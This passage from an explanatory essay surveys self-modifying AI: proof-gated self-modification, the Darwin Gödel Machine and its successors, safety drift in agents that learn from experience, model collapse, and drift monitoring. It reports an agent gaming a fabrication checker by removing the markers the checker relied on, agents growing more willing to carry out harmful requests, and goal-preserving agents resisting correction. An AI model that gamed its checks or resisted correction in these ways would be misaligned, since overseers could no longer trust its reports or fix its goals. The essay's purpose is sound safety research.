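The theorem doesn't apply directly to today's language models. Developers don't build them to maximise a fixed utility function, and it is usually the developers who change the weights. Goal preservation can also be undesirable, because a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its original utility function.

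### A proof for every change

Programmers have had a version of this problem since the 1980s, when computer scientists created languages in which a running program can inspect and change the rules that execute it. The languages were elegant, but programs written in them were very hard to reason about. In 1998 Mitchell Wand showed that, with one form of this access, two pieces of code can be safely treated as equivalent only if they are identical apart from the names of their variables. Even "1 + 2" and "3" are not equivalent, because a program that can inspect its own code can treat the sum differently from the number.

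Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes requiring a proof for every self-modification. A human, a language model or a search program suggests a change and supplies evidence that it meets a stated policy. A small trusted program, the *gate*, checks the evidence and admits or refuses the change, so nobody has to trust whoever suggested it. Amin argues that this is becoming practical because proof checkers have improved and language models can now suggest changes together with their proofs.

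Her main example is a language in which programs can change what it means to apply one thing to another. Normally a number can't act as a function, so the expression `(2 3 4)` has no value. One proposed change makes it mean 2 × 3 × 4. The proof checker Lean verifies an accompanying proof that everything that worked before still gives the same result, so the gate accepts the change. Then `(2 3 4)` gives 24, and `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. Another proposal would double every numerical result. No proof can show that this preserves the old results, so the gate rejects it.

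If each admitted change preserves all earlier results, then so does a sequence of a million changes. Testing leaves a small, constant risk of admitting a harmful change each time, and this risk builds up over many changes. A valid proof removes the risk, as long as its assumptions hold.

We think this design avoids the Löbian obstacle because people vouch for the checker, so the system never has to prove that the checker's proofs are true. In Amin's system, a program can change the gate's policy, but only through another gate one level up, and the trusted checker stays in place. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *seeking collaborators* suggested something similar for AI in general. If researchers assume that some "fixed meta level" of the learning algorithm never changes, they may find it easier to prove that the AI will have desirable properties. The drawback is that the AI can't improve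 that level by itself.

The example in Amin's paper guarantees much less than safety. Preserving old results doesn't restrict expressions that previously had no value, so a change that made `(2 3 4)` equal 9 would also meet the policy. The method also requires a precise policy. A programmer can define what it means to preserve the results of a calculation, but nobody has a comparable definition of honesty for a neural network.

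### When the concepts change

People have to state an invariant in the concepts they have now, and a self-modifying system may acquire structure that those concepts don't fit. For example, a rule that a newborn baby must stay with its mother had only one meaning for most of history. Since the 1980s, one woman has been able to supply the egg and another to give birth, so a hospital could follow the rule in two incompatible ways.

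An invariant can also hold without serving its purpose. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem only shows that the chess agent won't replace its utility function. The agent might instead tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. The agent would then stop playing good chess, even though its utility function hadn't changed.

Proofs also depend on assumptions about the world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents based on proof must assume something about which environments are likely, and that even finding a correlation between actions and observations assumes a reliable memory. Real software has had this problem. In 2013 researchers proved that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, could stop programs from leaking data to one another, but their proof didn't cover leaks through timing. In 2018 the Spectre attacks showed that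 programs on most modern processors could read secrets by timing certain operations.

We think the best reply is that people can state some invariants in terms of the base rules, which don't change. One such invariant is that the system will never write outside a certain part of memory, and another is that no new code will run until the gate has checked it. These statements keep their meaning whatever concepts the system acquires. A proof still depends on assumptions about hardware, but people at least have to write them down to complete it, so engineers know what to check and can repair the proof when an assumption fails.

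Proof in advance works better for limits on what a system can do than for the effects people care about. A proof that an AI can only send text to its users doesn't show that the text will be true, or that the text won't persuade someone to do what the AI can't do directly.

People could also keep the power to revise the invariant, by proving that no change to the gate's policy takes effect without their approval. They could then settle a question like the one about mothers when it arises. Everitt's theorem suggests that they shouldn't count on the agent to want this, so the gate would have to enforce it. But approval protects them only if they understand the new concepts well enough to know what they are approving, and Hänni argues that this understanding will fall behind.

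## Self-modifying AI systems observed in operation

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. The system it describes changes its own code, tries the new version on programming problems and records how well it does. This lets people observe what such a system builds, but it gives no guarantee about later versions.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

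The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a frozen language model and Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. In each round the system picks an agent from an archive. A second language model reads the logs of that agent's failures and suggests an improvement, and the agent then edits a copy of its own code. It can change its tools, its instructions to the model and the order in which it works, but not the tests, the archive or the rule for picking agents from it. A new agent joins the archive only if it can still edit code, and about half of the new agents met this condition.

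The rule for picking parents gives each agent a weight

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of test problems it solves and $n$ is the number of working children it already has. With no children, an agent that solves 50% of the problems has a weight of 0.5, and one that solves 20% has a weight of about 0.047. The better agent is therefore ten times as likely to become a parent. After nine working children its weight falls to 0.05, and the two are about equally likely.

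The first agent solved 20% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software, and the best agent after 80 rounds solved 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Most of the improvements sound ordinary. One agent, from which many later agents descended, gained a tool that replaces an exact piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file. Others made several attempts at a problem and used a language model to choose the best.

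Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. When changed to always pick the highest scorer, the system reached only 39.7%. It reached 23% when it kept only the latest working version, and 39% when the original agent made all the edits. An agent's current score was thus a poor guide to which agents would have the best descendants.

A full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, which limits how often anyone can repeat it. Three runs on Polyglot had an average final score of 40.7% on a small test set, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. The final score was therefore fairly repeatable, as fitness was in Lenski's bacterial populations, but nobody seems to have forecast the score or which tools the agents would build.

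Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tried to use the system to fix a fault in the language model, which sometimes wrote that it had run a tool when it hadn't. The agents' code logged markers whenever a tool really ran, and a checking program counted a fabrication if those markers appeared in the model's own text. In a run of 150 rounds, one agent got a perfect score after two changes by removing the markers, which it had been told to leave alone. The checking program then found no fabrications, but the fault remained. Another agent got the second-highest score by actually reducing the fabrications.

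The researchers had expected this kind of cheating and had hidden the checking program from the agents. Agents cheated more often when the program wasn't hidden. But even when it was, an agent could still alter the evidence the program relied on, much as Everitt's chess agent might tamper with the software that reports its wins.

### Improving the improver

Because the scores are unreliable, the Huxley-Gödel Machine rates each agent on the combined results of its descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's designers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing these long-run results exactly would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate them by producing and testing some of the descendants.

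In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, human-written procedure produced the suggestions for improvement. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put this procedure inside the program that the agents can edit. The language models, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for picking parents stayed fixed. The team ran the system five times for 100 rounds, on two tasks at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing the reward function for training a simulated robot.

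Median accuracy on new papers rose from 0 to 71%. The first agent scored 0 only because it failed to answer in the required format, so these figures exaggerate the gain. The original Darwin Gödel Machine also had a median of 0, and a version adapted to the task by hand reached 59%. The difference between 59% and 71% could be due to chance.

Some agents built themselves a program for tracking their scores and a memory for notes about earlier versions. In one note, an agent recorded that the latest version had become far too lenient, accepting 94% of papers, and a later note contained a correction. Nobody had programmed these features. The system acquired them, and they affect how it acquires further structure.

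To test whether the agents had become better at improving other agents, the researchers gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They kept each improver fixed while it made 50 new agents. The original improver had a median gain of 0, while improvers that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots raised the score from 0 to 0.63. This is good evidence that the ability to improve agents carried over to the new task, but it is not evidence of acceleration. When the improvers could keep changing for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those starting from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that chance could explain.

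*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is unusual in including a model that predicts which method should do better. In the model, an agent is a row of components, some of them faulty, and it solves a task only if every component the task needs is sound. After one failure, any of those components could be at fault. Comparing that failure with a second one, or with another agent's success on the same task, narrows the possibilities. The model therefore predicts that agents will improve faster if they can make such comparisons than if they study one failure at a time, as in the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

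After 24 self-edits and 200 test attempts, the new system had raised its score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%, compared with 77.9% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. On SWE-bench, the new system scored 78.3% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 73.3%, a difference of only three problems out of 60, and the team ran few repeats. The model also does not predict which edits the agents will make. Not every gain carried over to other tests. On a harder set of software problems, the Huxley-Gödel agent that had evolved on Polyglot solved 13.3%, compared with 16.7% for the unmodified agent and 26.7% for the Mendel agent.

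All these systems keep the language model fixed and rely on it for most of what they do. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats the model and the test results as fixed resources and the agents' code as changeable state, so a fixed interpreter with access to those resources could run the whole process.

### Agents that learn from experience

Many agents keep notes on past tasks and read them before starting new ones, without changing their own code. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how keeping such notes affects safety. A coding agent with a frozen language model collected strategies from ordinary programming problems over three rounds. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of these requests that it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its notes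 only as a reference raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

The researchers also followed some systems over time. Two language models that changed their own weights by training on problems they had set themselves became gradually less safe over 200 training steps. A customer-service agent with a memory behaved well until about round 60 of 100, then suddenly began to make many more unsafe decisions. The researchers found in the logs that shortly before this, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. Each check used only ten test questions, so the size of the jump is uncertain. But the change is a clear case of contingency, because a single event stayed in the agent's memory and shaped its later decisions.

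In another of their experiments, a search program spent 20 rounds redesigning the steps an agent followed when writing code. The best design had the agent write three answers, then combine or choose among them. With this design, the agent refused 5.6% of harmful requests, down from 36.3%. The last step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request tends to be the most dangerous.

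A memory also makes the prompt longer, which might by itself make a model less careful. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents collected experience only from harmless tasks. For comparison, the researchers replaced the notes with the same amount of text in the general instructions. The table shows the share of harmful web-browsing requests that the agents carried out.

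| Language model | Before | With experience | With extra text instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the notes therefore caused most of the change. Notes from harmless tasks describe how to get things done and rarely when to refuse. Safety fell further when the agents read more of these notes at once. Adding records of refusals made the agents safer but also led them to refuse some harmless requests. The rates rose early and didn't come back down, and safety continued to decline in a run of more than 800 steps.

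The direction of this result was partly foreseeable, because earlier studies had found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. The direction is easier to predict now that seven models have all changed in the same way. The size of the change is harder to forecast, since it ranges from 5 to 16 percentage points in the table.

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison in *SEABench*. They gave a personal assistant access to a fictional person's email, calendar and finances, and let it update its instructions, memory or tools during a series of ordinary tasks. They then switched off updating and tested the assistant's safety alongside that of a copy that had never updated. A failure counted only if the copy behaved safely and a language model acting as judge traced the failure to an earlier update. Such failures occurred with all three language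 models and all three kinds of update, though the updated assistants completed more tasks in all but one comparison.

We can't infer from these results how often ordinary use would lead to failures. The researchers revised the tasks in search of failures, and began with safety tests that the copy had already passed. They did this partly because the same series of tasks can lead to a harmful update in one run, a different update in another and none in a third.

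*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) makes the stronger claim that safety inevitably erodes in a closed society of self-evolving agents. Its formal result is that, under certain assumptions, such a society can't combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation and unchanging safety. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) treats this result as a design constraint rather than a universal law, and describes how often agents drift when nobody is attacking them as an open question. We agree with the survey, because a fixed outside check, like the gate in Amin's proposal, means that the agents are not completely isolated.

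### Models trained on their own output

When models train repeatedly on earlier models' output, people can often predict the long-run result from the setup. As *Technohybridism* (2026) recounts, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that careless training of this kind makes the rarer parts of the original data disappear. Researchers call the resulting decline *model collapse*.

To see why, suppose the real data are a bag of ten balls, each a different colour. A simple model generates data by drawing a ball at random, noting its colour and putting it back. Ten draws determine the colours of the balls in the next bag, which replaces the first, and so on. The chance that a particular colour never comes up in ten draws is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, so three or four colours usually vanish in the first round, and a colour that has vanished can't come back.

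Let $D$ be the chance that two draws from the bag, with the ball put back in between, give different colours. It starts at 0.9. In the next bag, there is a one-in-ten chance that both draws pick the same ball. Otherwise they pick two balls whose colours came from independent draws from the old bag. So on average

$$D_{\text{new}}=\left(1-\tfrac{1}{10}\right)D_{\text{old}}.$$

After 20 rounds the average is about 0.11, and after 50 it is below 0.005. Eventually all ten balls will have the same colour. Anyone can predict this from the rules, but predicting which colour will be left requires knowing the draws, since each colour has an equal chance.

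The outcome changes if people keep the old data. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) calls the first procedure "Replace" and contrasts it with "Accumulate", in which each round adds generated data to everything already there. If ten new balls join a bag of $N$, diversity falls on average by a fraction $10/(N+10)^2$. That is 1/40 in the first round, 1/90 in the second and 1/160 in the third. Over an endless number of rounds, the average diversity approaches

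$$0.9\prod_{k=2}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{1}{10k^2}\right)\approx 0.84.$$

It never falls below this, for the same reason that the machine with a rapidly shrinking yearly risk had an even chance of never failing. After 100 rounds only about 1% of the balls are real, but the bag is so large that ten unrepresentative draws hardly affect it.

Fresh real data can also bring back what the model has lost. Suppose people go back to replacing the bag each round, but each draw has a one-in-ten chance of coming from the original bag. Average diversity then settles at about 0.57 instead of falling to zero.

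*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two sources of error in real models besides random sampling: limits on what a network can represent and imperfect training. These can reverse the direction of the drift. In an experiment in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), the generated data spread out more with each round when only a tenth of the training data were fresh. Researchers also disagree about whether accumulating data prevents collapse or only delays it, according to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), so the answer for the bag may not hold for real models.

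Training a model on its own output doesn't always harm it. It worked for AlphaZero because the rules of the game determined who had won. Programming tests play a similar role in the Darwin Gödel Machine. In both cases, information from outside the model corrects some of its mistakes, whereas the bag has no such correction under "Replace".

### Tracking drift over longer runs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour in the agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced. But even if none of 80 changes is harmful, the true rate of harmful changes could be as high as one in 27, at the usual 95% confidence level. A thousand changes at that rate would include about 37 harmful ones. The system also never retrained its language model, which would have been much more expensive, so its record is weak evidence about systems that do.

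Extrapolating from short runs is risky. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents' behaviour changed significantly after about 1,000 interactions, a figure the survey treats as only a rough order of magnitude. The simulation models drift as diffusion, the gradual result of many small random changes. That model doesn't fit the customer-service agent's sudden change or the consistent shift towards carrying out harmful requests.

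*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends giving agents an ordinary stream of tasks, without attacks, and repeating a fixed set of safety tests as the agents change. It also recommends recording the changes the system rejected, since the accepted changes alone don't show what the selection favoured. A study like this could estimate how often drift happens, whereas published examples probably overrepresent striking failures.

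The tests should compare each version with the first one as well as with its predecessor. With 300 questions and a pass rate of 90%, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points, so a decline of 0.1 points per round would be too small to detect between consecutive versions but would add up to 10 points after 100 rounds.

Fixed tests can only detect changes that somebody thought to test for. The alignment researcher Quintin Pope and his collaborators propose collecting many outputs from an old and a new version of a model and using software to group them by content, without preset categories. Another model then labels the groups. If 90% of the outputs in a group labelled "positive statements about geese" come from the new version, training has probably made the model more positive about geese. The researchers also worry that words will gradually change meaning as models train on text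 they have selected themselves. A model might then give the same reassuring answers as before while behaving differently.

A related proposal, *Benchmarks for Stable Reflectivity*, would test whether models can recognise influences on their own values. The test would cover five skills, with about 300 questions for each. These skills include predicting how an event would change the model's values and judging whether that change would be desirable. A model could answer every question well and its values could still drift, or it could answer dishonestly, so the proposal also discusses measuring the model's internal activity.

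Archives would also let researchers replay an agent's history, as Blount did with frozen bacteria. When a failure appears, they could restart the agent many times from each earlier version to find the point after which the failure becomes likely. This would be expensive for the Darwin Gödel Machine, at $22,000 a run, but should be much cheaper for an agent that changes only its notes.
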